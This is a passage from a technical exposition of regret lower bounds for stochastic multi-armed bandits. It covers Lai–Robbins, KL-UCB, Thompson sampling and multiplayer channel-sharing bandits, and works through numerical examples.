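These figures probably understate the length of the linear phase, especially when there are many arms. At first, each of K arms receives only about one pull in K, so evidence about any one arm should take K times as long to accumulate. A further bound by Garivier and colleagues has this dependence on K. It applies only to learners that treat identical best arms alike and pull the best arms no less often when the others get worse. In their example, seven Bernoulli arms have means of 0.05, 0.048, 0.047 and so on down to 0.043. The first bound guarantees the worst arm half of an equal share for about 231 rounds. The second applies for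 about 1,619 rounds, during which the six inferior arms together receive at least 43% of the pulls.

After the linear phase there is a transition, in which the learner begins to tell the arms apart, and only then does the regret become logarithmic. For this last phase Garivier and colleagues prove that

E[Nₐ(T)] ≥ log T / K_inf(νₐ, μ⋆) − O(log log T),

provided that the learner never exceeds C log T/Δₐ² expected pulls of any inferior arm on any instance, for some constant C, and that K_inf changes smoothly with μ⋆. The negative correction is real. Honda and Takemura had already found an algorithm for bounded rewards whose pull counts fall short of log T/K_inf by an amount of order log log T. Regret can therefore fall further and further below the Lai–Robbins formula in absolute terms while the ratio of the two tends to 1. The explicit version of the bound has little practical use, however.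 With two arms and C = 1, its conditions hold only from about 7 × 10¹³ rounds.

### Why a short horizon requires less evidence

A rough calculation by Bubeck shows what should replace log T when the horizon is short. Suppose one arm has mean 1/2 and the other has mean 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ. Let τ be the expected number of pulls that the learner gives the second arm when it is the worse one. Those pulls cost Δτ. After τ observations, the learner still mistakes the better version for the worse with a probability of roughly e^(−τΔ²), and this mistake costs about ΔT. The two regrets therefore add up to at least about

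Δτ + ΔT e^(−τΔ²).

The sum is smallest at τ = log(TΔ²)/Δ², where one more pull adds as much regret as it prevents. Its minimum value is about log(TΔ²)/Δ.

For a fixed gap, log(TΔ²) differs from log T by the constant 2 log(1/Δ), which disappears from the theorem because it goes to zero when divided by log T. The constant has a large effect at short horizons, reducing the logarithm from 6.9 to 2.3 when Δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000. A learner that wrongly abandons an arm with a small advantage loses little over 1,000 rounds, so it needs less evidence than the asymptotic formula implies.

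Garivier and colleagues prove a rigorous version for Gaussian arms with variance 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean Δ or −Δ. For every learner and every horizon, the larger of the two regrets is at least

min{ W(TΔ²/1.2)/(2Δ), ΔT/2 },

where W(u) is the Lambert function, the number w that solves w e^w = u. It grows like log u but is somewhat smaller. For Δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000 the bound is 8.2, a modest figure next to the formula's 138, but one that no learner can beat on both instances.

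At long horizons this bound grows like log T/(2Δ), a quarter of the Lai–Robbins value, because it also applies to learners that are given the size of the gap in advance. Such a learner only has to distinguish a mean of Δ from a mean of −Δ. These means are 2Δ apart, so each pull gives 2Δ² nats of information instead of Δ²/2.

### From log T to √(KT)

The minimax bound grows like √(KT) instead of log T because the worst gap shrinks as T grows. With a smaller gap, each mistake adds less regret, but the learner takes longer to detect the gap. For two Gaussian arms with gap Δ, the regret cannot exceed ΔT, and for a good learner it is also at most about (2/Δ) log T. These two expressions are equal at Δ = √(2 log T/T), where both are √(2T log T). Replacing log T by log(TΔ²) removes the extra logarithm, since TΔ² is constant when Δ is a constant divided by √T, and the regret is then of order √T.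 In the bound of Garivier and colleagues, the worst gap is about 1.8/√T, and the regret is at least about 0.277 √T on one of the two instances. At T = 10,000, that is a gap of 0.018 and a regret of about 28.

With K arms and rewards between 0 and 1, every learner has regret of at least min{√(KT), T}/20 on some instance. Garivier and colleagues re-derive the classical argument, which starts from K Bernoulli arms that all have mean 1/2. At least one arm receives no more than T/K pulls on average. If that arm's mean is raised to 1/2 + ε, each pull of it supplies about 2ε² nats of evidence of the change, so the total is at most about 2ε²T/K. When ε is a small multiple of √(K/T), the learner will often fail to notice the better arm and lose about εT, which is proportional to √(KT). *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* states that algorithms attain the rate √(KT), up to a constant, whenever T is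 at least K.

In the minimax bound, the instance is chosen after T is fixed, so the worst gap depends on the horizon. A gap of 0.018 is the worst at T = 10,000 but easy at T = 10¹⁰, where the Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of about 2,560 for it, while the worst gap at that horizon forces a regret of about 27,700.

In *Refining the Confidence Level for Optimistic Bandit Strategies*, Lattimore (2018) constructed ADA-UCB, an algorithm for unit-variance Gaussian arms that is both asymptotically optimal on every instance and within a constant factor of √(KT) on the worst one. Neither property implies the other. Lattimore remarks that an asymptotically optimal algorithm may have an "outrageous burn-in time". He also considers MOSS, which attains the minimax rate, on an instance where one arm has a gap of 1/K and K − 2 arms have a gap of 1. At T = K³ its regret is at least of order K², compared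 with K log K for an ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm. The exploration bonus in MOSS shrinks as K grows, which works well when all K arms are close. Here only two arms are close, and the bonus becomes too small before the learner can reliably tell them apart. The failure becomes extreme only with about 1,000 arms.

When there are many unequal gaps, it is hard to find the right expression inside the logarithm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi conjectured in 2012 that some algorithm has regret of order Σ (Δₐ + log(T/H)/Δₐ), where H is the sum of 1/Δₐ² over the inferior arms. Lattimore disproved this with the same set of gaps and T = K². H is then at least T, so the conjecture implies that some algorithm has regret of at most order K. Such an algorithm would pull some arm with gap 1 only a bounded number of times on average. If that arm were the best, the algorithm would overlook it with a probability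 that does not shrink as K grows, and its regret would be of order K².

### Two instances at a fixed horizon

Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, found a minimax counterpart to the Lai–Robbins bound that holds for finite samples. One arm has the same distribution in both of their instances. The other has a mean higher by Δ in one instance and lower by Δ in the other, and I is the KL divergence from its worse version to its better one. For every ε between 0 and 1, once T is large enough, the larger of the two regrets is at least

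(1 − ε)² (Δ/I) log T.

This bound resembles a single term of the Lai–Robbins sum, but it applies to every learner, including those that are not uniformly good, and it comes with an explicit condition on T. However, it guarantees large regret on only one of the two instances, without specifying which. For Gaussian arms with variance 1, I is 2Δ² and the bound is again close to log T/(2Δ) when ε is small. With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 1/2, the condition on T holds only from about 10¹⁴ rounds. For horizons up to about 1/I, which is 50 rounds in this example, the same method gives a lower bound proportional to T.

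Kulkarni and Lugosi also proved that for every learner and every horizon T, there is an instance with two Bernoulli arms on which the learner's regret is at least (1 − ε)ΔT/2, almost as much as that of choosing arms by coin toss. Here Δ is the gap of that instance, which may be tiny. At T = 10,000, for example, a gap of 0.0001 is practically undetectable, but choosing by coin toss loses only half a unit of reward in total. The result therefore shows that a learner may choose the wrong arm in nearly half of all rounds, but it doesn't imply that the learner loses much reward.

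Regret can be large if the noise variance has no upper limit. Suppose one arm has a known mean of 0 and the other is Gaussian with mean Δ or −Δ. For any gap Δ and horizon T, a large enough variance makes the two cases almost indistinguishable, so every learner has regret of nearly ΔT/2 in at least one of them.

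## What does the bound assume, and can it be reached?

The Lai–Robbins proof compares the true instance with an altered one where an inferior arm is made the best. The altered instance must belong to the class of instances being considered, the learner must do well on it, and only pulls of the changed arm may help tell the two instances apart. If any of these conditions fails, regret can be far below the Lai–Robbins formula.

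For example, a learner that always pulls arm 1 has zero regret when arm 1 is best. It needs no evidence about the other arms, because it would keep pulling arm 1 even if another arm were better.

A milder fault weakens the bound but doesn't remove it. Suppose a learner still pulls arms other than the best about √T times on the altered instance. The inequality of Garivier and colleagues then requires only ½ log T nats of evidence, which halves the lower bound on pulls of the inferior arm. With T^β such pulls, the bound is multiplied by 1 − β. The definition of a uniformly good learner requires regret to grow more slowly than every positive power of T because a weaker condition would not give the full constant.

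### Learners that know the best mean

Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, studied a two-armed bandit whose learner knows both means but not which arm has which. The higher mean is 0 and the lower is −Δ, and the rewards have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance 1. The learner pulls each arm once. After that, it pulls the arm with the higher average reward if that average is above −Δ/2, and otherwise pulls both arms once more. Its regret is at most Δ + 16/Δ at every horizon.

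The proof bounds the probability that an arm's average is on the wrong side of −Δ/2. After s pulls, this probability is at most e^(−sΔ²/8), and the sum over all s is at most 8/Δ². After the initial pulls, the learner chooses the inferior arm only if that arm's average is above −Δ/2 or the best arm's is below it, so the expected number of such pulls is at most 16/Δ². With a gap of 0.1, the regret never exceeds about 160. The Lai–Robbins formula for two Gaussian arms with this gap is 20 log T, which passes 160 at about round 3,000 and keeps growing.

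This does not contradict the theorem, because the only alternative to the true instance is the one with the two arms swapped. A swap changes the distribution of both arms, so pulling the best arm also helps tell the instances apart, without adding regret. In the Lai–Robbins proof, the best arm has the same distribution in both instances, so pulling it does not help distinguish them.

Knowing the gap alone is not enough for bounded regret. The two-instance bound of order log T/(2Δ) in the previous section already applies to learners that know Δ. Knowing the best mean alone is enough, as Lai and Robbins had already proved in 1984. Bubeck and colleagues, who mention that result, nevertheless stated that a learner with only this knowledge must have regret of order (log T)/Δ for some gap at each horizon. Garivier and colleagues report that this dependence on log T is incorrect, and they analyze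 an algorithm whose regret is at most

Σ (36 log(17/Δₐ)/Δₐ + 3Δₐ),

with the sum over the inferior arms. The algorithm treats an arm with n pulls as a candidate if its average is less than √(4 log n / n) below the known best mean. It pulls a random candidate, or every arm once if there are none. For a single inferior arm with a gap of 0.1, the guarantee is about 1,850 at every horizon. For two Gaussian arms, their lower bound approaches 1/Δ, or 10 in this case, so they leave open whether the factor log(1/Δ) is necessary.

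Bounded regret is also possible without prior knowledge if the learner sees both arms' rewards in every round. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the learner can then pull the arm with the higher average, and its regret stays of order 1/Δ. The logarithm therefore comes from seeing only the pulled arm's reward.

### Classes with too few or too many alternatives

Lai and Robbins assumed that every distribution in the class has others with means just above its own. Suppose instead that the arms are Bernoulli and their means can only be multiples of 0.1, up to 0.9. If the best arm has mean 0.7 and another has mean 0.5, the Lai–Robbins formula says the second arm contributes 0.2/kl(0.5, 0.7), or 2.29, to the constant. However, the second arm would need a mean of at least 0.8 to be the best. Each pull supplies kl(0.5, 0.8) ≈ 0.223 nats of evidence against a mean of 0.8, compared with 0.087 against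 a mean of 0.7, so the proof supports a contribution of only 0.90. If the best mean is 0.9, the class contains no better arm and the bound is zero.

At the other extreme, logarithmic regret is impossible when the class contains too many alternatives, as the class of all distributions with a finite mean does. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (2020) shows that it is also impossible when every arm's rewards are bounded but the learner does not know the upper limit, even if it knows the lower one. Suppose that an arm has mean 0.7 and the best mean is 0.9. In the alternative, the arm's reward follows its original distribution with probability 0.999 and is 201 with probability 0.001, which raises its mean just above 0.9. An ordinary reward is almost equally likely in both cases, so a pull gives only log(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats, of information for telling the two cases apart. Making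 the large reward rarer and larger reduces this towards zero.

One remedy is to restrict the class, for example by assuming a known bound on the moments of the rewards. Another is to accept slightly more regret. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, analyze an algorithm that forces a pull whenever some arm has had fewer than g(t) pulls by round t, where g can be any suitable schedule that grows even slightly faster than log t. For all light-tailed rewards, including those of unknown scale, its expected regret is at most g(T) Σ Δₐ plus an instance-dependent constant. Regret over this class can therefore grow at rates arbitrarily close to log T, though not at log T itself.

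### The algorithm of Lai and Robbins

Lai and Robbins showed that the bound is tight under their assumptions by constructing an algorithm that attains it. At each round, the algorithm picks as leader the arm with the highest estimated mean among those that have received at least a fixed share of all pulls so far. The share must be less than 1/K, and it prevents an arm from becoming leader because of a few lucky rewards. The other arms take turns as challengers. The algorithm pulls the challenger if an upper confidence bound on its mean is at least as high as the leader's estimated mean, and otherwise pulls the leader.

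For Bernoulli arms, the learner can make this comparison without computing the confidence bound. A challenger with n pulls and average p̂, facing a leader with a higher average p̂⋆, gets another pull at round t if

n kl(p̂, p̂⋆) ≤ log t.

The left-hand side is the evidence that the challenger is worse than the leader appears to be. The learner therefore samples an inferior arm until the evidence against that arm reaches log t nats, the amount the lower bound requires.

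Suppose that after 1,000 rounds with two arms, one arm has an average reward of 0.9 from 960 pulls and the other has an average of 0.7 from 40 pulls. The evidence against the second arm is 40 × 0.154 ≈ 6.1 nats, which is below the threshold of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so the learner pulls that arm when its turn comes. With 45 pulls and the same average, the evidence would roughly reach the threshold.

Lai and Robbins proved that their algorithm pulls each inferior arm at most (1/KL(νₐ, ν⋆) + o(1)) log T times in expectation, where o(1) tends to zero as T grows. Together with the lower bound, this implies that its regret divided by log T converges to the Lai–Robbins constant. They verified the conditions for Gaussian, Bernoulli, Poisson and double exponential rewards. The upper bound holds without the assumption about slightly better distributions, but they needed that assumption to show that no other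 algorithm does better.

### Computing a KL-UCB index

According to Auer and colleagues, the confidence bounds in the 1985 algorithm are generally hard to compute. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, developed the same idea into a simpler algorithm with no leader and no turns. KL-UCB gives each arm an index, the largest mean q between 0 and 1 that satisfies

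n kl(p̂, q) ≤ log t + c log log t,

and pulls the arm with the highest index. The index is the highest mean that the evidence has not yet ruled out. The proof uses c = 3, but Garivier and Cappé recommend c = 0 in practice.

In the same record of 1,000 rounds, with c = 0, kl(0.7, q) may be at most 6.91/40 ≈ 0.173 for the arm with 40 pulls. It is 0.154 at q = 0.90 and 0.178 at q = 0.91, so the arm's index is q ≈ 0.908. For the arm with 960 pulls, the limit is 6.91/960 ≈ 0.0072 and the index is 0.932, so KL-UCB pulls the better arm. While the other arm is not pulled, its index rises slowly with log t, until it exceeds that of the better arm and the learner tries it again.

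With c = 3, the two indices are 0.949 and 0.942, and the learner pulls the arm with the lower average. The extra term divided by log t goes to zero as t grows, but at round 1,000 the term raises the required evidence from 6.9 to 12.7 nats.

Garivier and Cappé proved that, for any rewards between 0 and 1, the limit superior of KL-UCB's regret divided by log T is at most Σ Δₐ/kl(μₐ, μ⋆). For Bernoulli arms, this is the Lai–Robbins constant. The guarantee extends to other bounded rewards because Bernoulli rewards are the least concentrated for a given mean, but a better guarantee may be possible for those other rewards. For example, an arm that always gives rewards close to 0.7 is easier to judge than one that gives 0 or 1. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) covers rewards with finitely many possible values using empirical KL-UCB, a version that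 uses the whole observed distribution and not only its average.

### Order-optimal and asymptotically optimal

UCB1 also has logarithmic regret, but with a larger constant. Garivier and Cappé showed that halving its bonus to √(log t / (2n)), plus a small correction, lowers the coefficient in the regret bound from 8/Δ to 1/(2Δ) per arm. This version of UCB is KL-UCB with the divergence kl(p, q) replaced by 2(p − q)², which is never larger than kl(p, q). The next table applies the algorithms to the record above, without the corrections, and adds the coefficient of log T that the proofs guarantee on the five-arm instance.

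| Algorithm | Index, average 0.7 | Index, average 0.9 | Next pull | Guaranteed coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 1.288 | 1.020 | 0.7 arm | 156 |
| UCB with half the bonus | 0.994 | 0.960 | 0.7 arm | 9.75 |
| KL-UCB | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.9 arm | 5.00 |

Both UCB1 indices are above 1, although no arm's mean can be. The UCB1 bonus does not account for the low variance of a Bernoulli arm with a mean near 0.9.

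By a rough calculation, the proof overstates UCB1's regret by a factor of four, and the algorithm's actual regret is about eight times the lower bound. Together these account for the 31-fold difference between the UCB1 guarantee and the lower bound. In the long run, the index of the best arm is close to μ⋆, and an inferior arm's index falls to that level when √(2 log t / n) = Δ. Each inferior arm is therefore pulled about (2/Δ²) log T times and adds 2/Δ to the coefficient of log T in the regret, for a total of 39. At T = 1,000,000, this gives a regret of roughly 540, compared with 69 for the lower bound.

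KL-UCB is asymptotically optimal for Bernoulli arms, since its regret divided by log T converges to the constant in the lower bound. An order-optimal algorithm matches the bound up to a factor that is the same for all instances. UCB1's guarantee is order-optimal when all means lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because its coefficient of log T is then between 16 and about 44 times the lower bound's. It is not order-optimal over all Bernoulli arms, since this ratio grows without limit as the means approach 1. For means of 0.89 and 0.99, the ratio is about 135.

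### Thompson sampling and IMED

Gupta and colleagues name Thompson sampling and IMED alongside KL-UCB as algorithms that attain the lower bound on suitable classes. Thompson sampling uses posterior draws instead of an explicit confidence bound, and for Bernoulli arms it usually starts from a uniform prior. For an arm with 28 successes in 40 pulls, the chance of a draw above 0.9 is about 1 in 8,500. Each further pull at the same average multiplies this chance by about e^(−0.154), a reduction of roughly 14%. The learner therefore stops favouring the arm when the chance falls to about 1/t, which again takes about log t / 0.154 pulls.

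IMED (Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence), which Honda and Takemura published in 2015, adds the evidence against an arm to log n, where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled, and chooses the arm with the smallest total. In the example, the inferior arm's total is 40 × 0.154 + log 40 ≈ 9.8. The better arm has no evidence against it, so its total is log 960 ≈ 6.9. The learner returns to the inferior arm only after the better one has been pulled about 18,700 times. The log n term is why pull counts can fall short of log T/K_inf by an amount of order log log T, as the previous section described.

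### Why an idle arm needs a clock

All these algorithms use some information from outside an arm's own record. The UCB1 and KL-UCB indices depend on the round number, and the IMED index depends on which arm has the best average. Thompson sampling uses only an arm's own rewards, but it draws a new value for every arm in every round. Gore and Kalyanakrishnan (2026), in *Local Indices Are Not Enough*, studied algorithms that compute an arm's index only from that arm's own pulls, rewards and random bits, and update it only when they pull the arm. They proved that for every such algorithm there is an instance on which regret grows faster than every power of log T.

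The proof compares a three-arm problem with the two-arm problem left after removing the best arm. Suppose the means are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. While the learner pulls the 0.9 arm, the indices of the other two do not change. When it next pulls one of those two, it therefore chooses the same one it would if the 0.9 arm did not exist. Gore and Kalyanakrishnan label the arms so that ties cannot change this choice. If the learner pulls the two inferior arms τ times in total, its pulls of the 0.4 arm are the same as those it would make in a two-arm problem with τ rounds.

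Suppose that the regret is at most a power of log T on both problems. On the three-arm problem, τ is then at most about a power of log T. In the two-arm problem, where the 0.8 arm is the best, the learner pulls the 0.4 arm at most about a power of log τ times, which is at most about a power of log log T. But Theorem 2 of Lai and Robbins requires a number of pulls of the 0.4 arm proportional to log T in nearly every run of the three-arm problem, so the two bounds conflict.

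The asymptotic formulas give a sense of the conflict. At T = 10¹², an optimal learner pulls the 0.8 arm about 622 times and the 0.4 arm about 37 times, so τ is about 659. In a two-arm problem with 659 rounds, an optimal learner would pull the 0.4 arm only about 17 times. At T = 10²⁴, it would pull the 0.4 arm about 74 times, compared with about 19 in the corresponding two-arm problem. An idle arm carries no record of how many rounds have passed, so the learner has no reason to return to it as often as the long horizon requires.

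The Gittins index is one such frozen index. It is optimal for a Bayesian learner that discounts future rewards at a constant rate, but Gore and Kalyanakrishnan note that it leads to incomplete learning when regret is undiscounted.

The argument does not apply to Thompson sampling because an idle arm's value changes in every round. In the three-arm problem, the learner makes new draws for the 0.8 and 0.4 arms even while it pulls the 0.9 arm, so its later choices between them need not match those in the two-arm problem. An arm that has waited for 1,000 rounds has had 1,000 chances of a high draw, which serves the same purpose as making the index depend on the round number. Gore and Kalyanakrishnan also proved that Thompson sampling keeps regret of order log T with finitely many random bits per draw, if the number of bits grows faster than the arm's number of pulls. They leave open whether a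 single bit could suffice for a better-designed index.

Doing without a clock may add little regret at practical horizons. Gore and Kalyanakrishnan constructed a frozen-index algorithm that pulls an inferior arm at most a constant plus exp((log T)^γ) times in expectation, where γ can be any number slightly above (1 − μ⋆)/(1 − μₐ). That ratio is 1/2 for the 0.8 arm in the example. The exponential term eventually exceeds every power of log T, but with γ = 1/2 it passes the optimal 22.5 log T only at about 10²¹ rounds. The additive constant could matter much sooner. It is not known how close a frozen-index algorithm can come to a power of log T.

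## What is the lower bound when one controller moves several players?

Radio devices that share a set of channels are the standard example of a bandit with several players. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes licensed radio bands whose primary users pay for priority. Many bands stay largely unused, so other devices could transmit on them while the primary users are silent. Each of these devices can check only one channel at a time and does not know in advance how often each channel is free. The channels are the arms, a successful transmission is a reward of 1, and an arm's mean is the fraction of time its channel is free. If two devices transmit on the same free channel at once, neither message gets through.

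The survey calls this use of licensed bands a "futuristic application", but bandit algorithms already work on simpler networks. In an experiment by Moy and Besson in Rennes, France, a device on a low-power network for connected objects used an upper-confidence-bound algorithm to choose among three channels. After only 129 transmissions, its transmission rate was twice that of devices that chose channels at random. That device learned alone, but when many devices learn at once, each must also avoid the channels the others have chosen.

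### Collisions and feedback

The model has M players and K arms, with M smaller than K. In each round, every player pulls one arm, and each arm produces one random draw. A player that pulls an arm alone receives that arm's draw. If two or more players pull the same arm, they collide and each receives zero. The arms are homogeneous, meaning that each arm has the same mean for every player. In practice, a channel may work better for one device than for another, and that case needs a different benchmark.

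Number the arms from best to worst, so that μ₁ > μ₂ > … > μ_K. Players who knew the means would spread out over the M best arms, and regret compares the actual total reward with theirs:

R(T) = T (μ₁ + … + μ_M) − E[total reward of all players up to round T].

Two players on the five-arm instance (means 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4) can earn at most 1.7 per round in total. If one player tries the 0.7 arm instead of the 0.8 arm, the pair loses 0.1. If the two players collide, they lose all 1.7.

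Researchers distinguish several versions of the problem by what a player observes after a pull.

| Feedback | What the player observes | What a reward of zero reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Collision sensing | Its reward and whether it collided | Whether the cause was a collision |
| Statistic sensing | Its reward and the arm's draw | A collision if the draw was 1; otherwise unclear |
| No sensing | Its reward alone | Nothing about the cause |

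The statistic-sensing model suits a radio that listens for primary users before transmitting. The no-sensing model suits a simple connected device that waits for an acknowledgement from a base station and cannot determine why none has arrived. Besson and Kaufmann (2017) point out in *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* that this ambiguity makes Bernoulli rewards the hardest kind. If rewards have a continuous distribution, an arm almost never gives a reward of exactly zero, so a zero reveals a collision even without sensing.

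### The bound of Anantharam, Varaiya and Walrand

These distinctions don't matter when a central controller sees every observation and moves all the players. The controller never needs to let two players collide, so it chooses M different arms in each round and observes all M rewards. This problem, called the bandit with multiple plays, is older than the multiplayer model and has other uses, such as choosing adverts for a web page with several advertising slots.

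Anantharam, Varaiya and Walrand (1987), in *Asymptotically efficient allocation rules for the multiarmed bandit problem with multiple plays*, extended the Lai–Robbins bound to this problem. For Bernoulli arms, every uniformly good controller satisfies

lim inf R(T) / log T ≥ Σ (μ_M − μₐ) / kl(μₐ, μ_M),

where the sum runs over the arms outside the best M. With M = 1 this is the Lai–Robbins bound. With more players, the M-th best arm replaces the best arm, both in the gap and in the divergence.

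This follows from the choice of altered instance. With two players, the controller must determine whether the 0.7 arm is better than the 0.8 arm. It doesn't have to compare the 0.7 arm with the 0.9 arm, because it would keep a player on the 0.9 arm either way. If the 0.7 arm's true mean were 0.81, it would belong in the best pair with the 0.9 arm, and a controller that had abandoned it would lose 0.01 in every round.

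In general, raise the mean of an inferior arm a to μ_M + ε, for a small positive ε, and leave the other arms unchanged. The best M arms are now the original best M − 1 together with arm a. Every round without arm a costs at least ε on this instance, so a uniformly good controller leaves it out in only o(T^α) rounds on average, for every α > 0. On the true instance, the same controller pulls arm a only o(T^α) times. The fraction of rounds that include arm a must therefore be close to 0 on one instance and close to 1 on the other, exactly as in the single-player proof. The inequality of Garivier and colleagues again gives

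E[Nₐ(T)] kl(μₐ, μ_M + ε) ≥ (1 − o(1)) log T.

The controller sees M rewards per round instead of one, but this does not reduce how many pulls arm a needs, because only that arm's rewards differ between the two instances. Letting ε shrink to zero gives at least log T / kl(μₐ, μ_M) pulls of arm a in the long run. An altered mean above 0.9 would also give a valid bound for the 0.7 arm, but a weaker one, because each pull gives more evidence against a mean that high.

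Luedtke, Kaufmann and Chambaz (2016), in *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits*, prove the bound for more general classes of distributions, with K_inf(νₐ, μ_M) in place of the Bernoulli divergence. They use the older technique of Lai and Robbins to show that nearly every run contains at least about the required number of pulls.

### From pulls to regret

With one player, regret is exactly the sum of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls. With several players, the cost of a pull also depends on which of the best arms goes unused and on whether anyone collides. Besson and Kaufmann split the regret into three sums:

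R(T) = Σ_{a>M} (μ_M − μₐ) E[Nₐ(T)] + Σ_{a≤M} (μₐ − μ_M) (T − E[Nₐ(T)]) + Σₐ μₐ E[Cₐ(T)].

Here Nₐ(T) is the total number of times the players pull arm a, and Cₐ(T) is the number of those pulls that end in a collision. The first sum is the reward lost by pulling arms worse than the M-th best instead of the M-th best itself. The second is the additional reward lost when an arm better than the M-th best goes unused, and the third is the reward lost in collisions.

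A controller that avoids collisions needs to consider only the first two sums. Suppose it moves two players on the five-arm instance and pulls the 0.7 arm and the 0.5 arm once each. If it pulls them in separate rounds, with the other player on the 0.9 arm, it loses 0.1 in one round and 0.3 in the other, a total of 0.4. If it pulls both in the same round, it earns 1.2 instead of 1.7 and loses 0.5. The extra 0.1 is lost because neither player pulls the 0.9 arm in that round. *Optimal Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2015) uses a similar example to show that a controller can make the smallest possible number of inferior pulls and still fail to reach the regret bound. To reach it, almost all of the controller's exploratory pulls must replace pulls of the M-th best arm.

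When players can collide, the second sum may be negative, because several of them may pull a good arm in the same round. Besson and Kaufmann prove that the regret is still at least as large as the first sum. Pair each player that is alone on one of the best M arms with that arm, and pair the remaining players with the remaining best arms, all of which have means of at least μ_M. A remaining player on an inferior arm a receives an expected reward of at most μₐ, which is at least μ_M − μₐ below the mean of its paired arm. A remaining player that collides on one of the best arms receives nothing, which is at least μ_M below that mean. Each pull of an inferior arm therefore adds at least its gap to the regret, and multiplying the minimum number of pulls by the gaps gives the bound of Anantharam and colleagues.

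### Two players on the five-arm instance

With M = 2, the reference mean is 0.8, and three arms lie below it.

| Mean | Gap to 0.8 | kl(mean, 0.8) | Contribution to the constant | Pulls at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 3.55 | 490 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.223 | 1.34 | 62 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.382 | 1.05 | 36 |
| Total | | | 5.94 | |

The bound is about 5.94 log T, or roughly 82 at T = 1,000,000. Fewer than 600 of the two million pulls go to inferior arms.

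The inferior arm's mean comes first in the divergence because the controller has to interpret rewards from that arm. Proutiere and Wang (2019) use this order in *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits*. Boursier and Perchet reverse it in their survey, which would raise the constant to 6.64.

For one player the constant was 5.00. The 0.8 arm contributed 2.25 of that and now contributes nothing, since it is one of the two best arms. The 0.7 arm's contribution rises from 1.30 to 3.55, which almost exactly offsets that loss. Its gap has halved, but the controller needs more than five times as many pulls to rule it out, because a mean of 0.7 is much harder to distinguish from 0.8 than from 0.9. The net increase therefore comes from the 0.5 and 0.4 arms, whose combined contribution rises from 1.45 to 2.39.

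Adding players can raise or lower the bound. With three players, the reference arm has mean 0.7, the nearest inferior arm is 0.2 below it, and the constant falls to 3.86. With four players, the reference arm has mean 0.5 and the only inferior arm has mean 0.4, so the constant rises to 4.97. With five players, every arm is in use and the controller has nothing to learn. The constant depends mainly on how close the first excluded arms are to the M-th best arm, and the number of players affects it only by determining which arm is M-th best.

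### Controllers that reach the bound

Anantharam and colleagues also constructed an algorithm whose regret attains their bound on every instance. Komiyama and colleagues say that this algorithm relies on statistics that are difficult to compute. They proved that a simple extension of Thompson sampling, in which the controller pulls the M arms with the highest posterior draws, reaches the same constant for Bernoulli rewards.

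The main difficulty was to show that the controller rarely pulls two inferior arms in the same round. Roughly, a good algorithm pulls a given inferior arm in round t with probability of order 1/t, which adds up to order log T pulls. Thompson sampling draws independently for each arm, so it pulls two given inferior arms together with probability of about 1/t². The sum of 1/t² over all rounds is finite, so these joint pulls add only a bounded amount to the regret.

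That argument does not work for KL-UCB, because past rewards determine its indices, and the indices of two inferior arms might rise above the others at the same time. In simulations by Komiyama and colleagues, KL-UCB also seemed to reach the bound, but they could not prove that it does. Luedtke and colleagues proved it a year later, using the lower bound itself as a step. The bound implies that in nearly every run, the algorithm pulls each inferior arm often enough to learn a good deal about it. It therefore seldom overestimates these arms badly enough for them to displace an arm clearly better than the M-th best.

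The result also covers ties for the M-th place. Suppose two players face arms with means 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Playing either 0.8 arm alongside the 0.9 arm is optimal, so neither 0.8 arm contributes to the bound. The controller still has to pull both of them more often than any fixed multiple of log T, because either could be better than the other by a margin too small for that many pulls to detect. Those pulls add no regret if they only replace pulls of the other tied arm.

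A different design prevents joint exploration by letting at most one player explore at a time. Proutiere and Wang observe that, in each round, a controller can pull the M − 1 arms with the highest average rewards so far and use only its remaining pull to explore, guided by KL-UCB indices.

### The same bound without a controller

Players are decentralised if each chooses its arm from its own observations alone. The bound of Anantharam and colleagues also applies to them, because a controller can imitate any decentralised algorithm. The controller runs a copy of each player's program, gives it the observations that player would have had, and pulls the arms that the copies choose. When several copies choose the same arm, the controller reports a collision to them, pulls the arm once, and sends the spare players to unused arms without passing the rewards from those arms to the copies.

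Rewards are never negative, so the controller earns at least as much as the decentralised players would. If their algorithm is uniformly good, the controller's is too, so the lower bound applies to the controller's regret. The players' regret is at least as large, so researchers use the centralised bound as a benchmark for decentralised algorithms under every kind of feedback.

A controller can imitate decentralised players, but they cannot in general imitate a controller, which combines everyone's observations and assigns the arms. Decentralised players may therefore be unable to reach the bound, even though a controller can.

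Collisions are one obstacle to matching the bound. On the five-arm instance with two players, the bound of 82 at a million rounds equals the loss from about 48 collisions. To match the constant, the players' total loss from collisions must grow more slowly than log T, even though they start with no agreement about who takes which arm.

The other obstacle is that the evidence is scattered across the players. A controller needs about 490 pulls of the 0.7 arm over a million rounds, and it can divide them among the players in any way. Two players who learned nothing from each other would each need about 490 pulls to rule the arm out. With M such players, the regret from exploration would be M times the centralised bound, and for several years researchers believed that no decentralised algorithm could avoid this.

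## Does removing the controller multiply the bound by the number of players?

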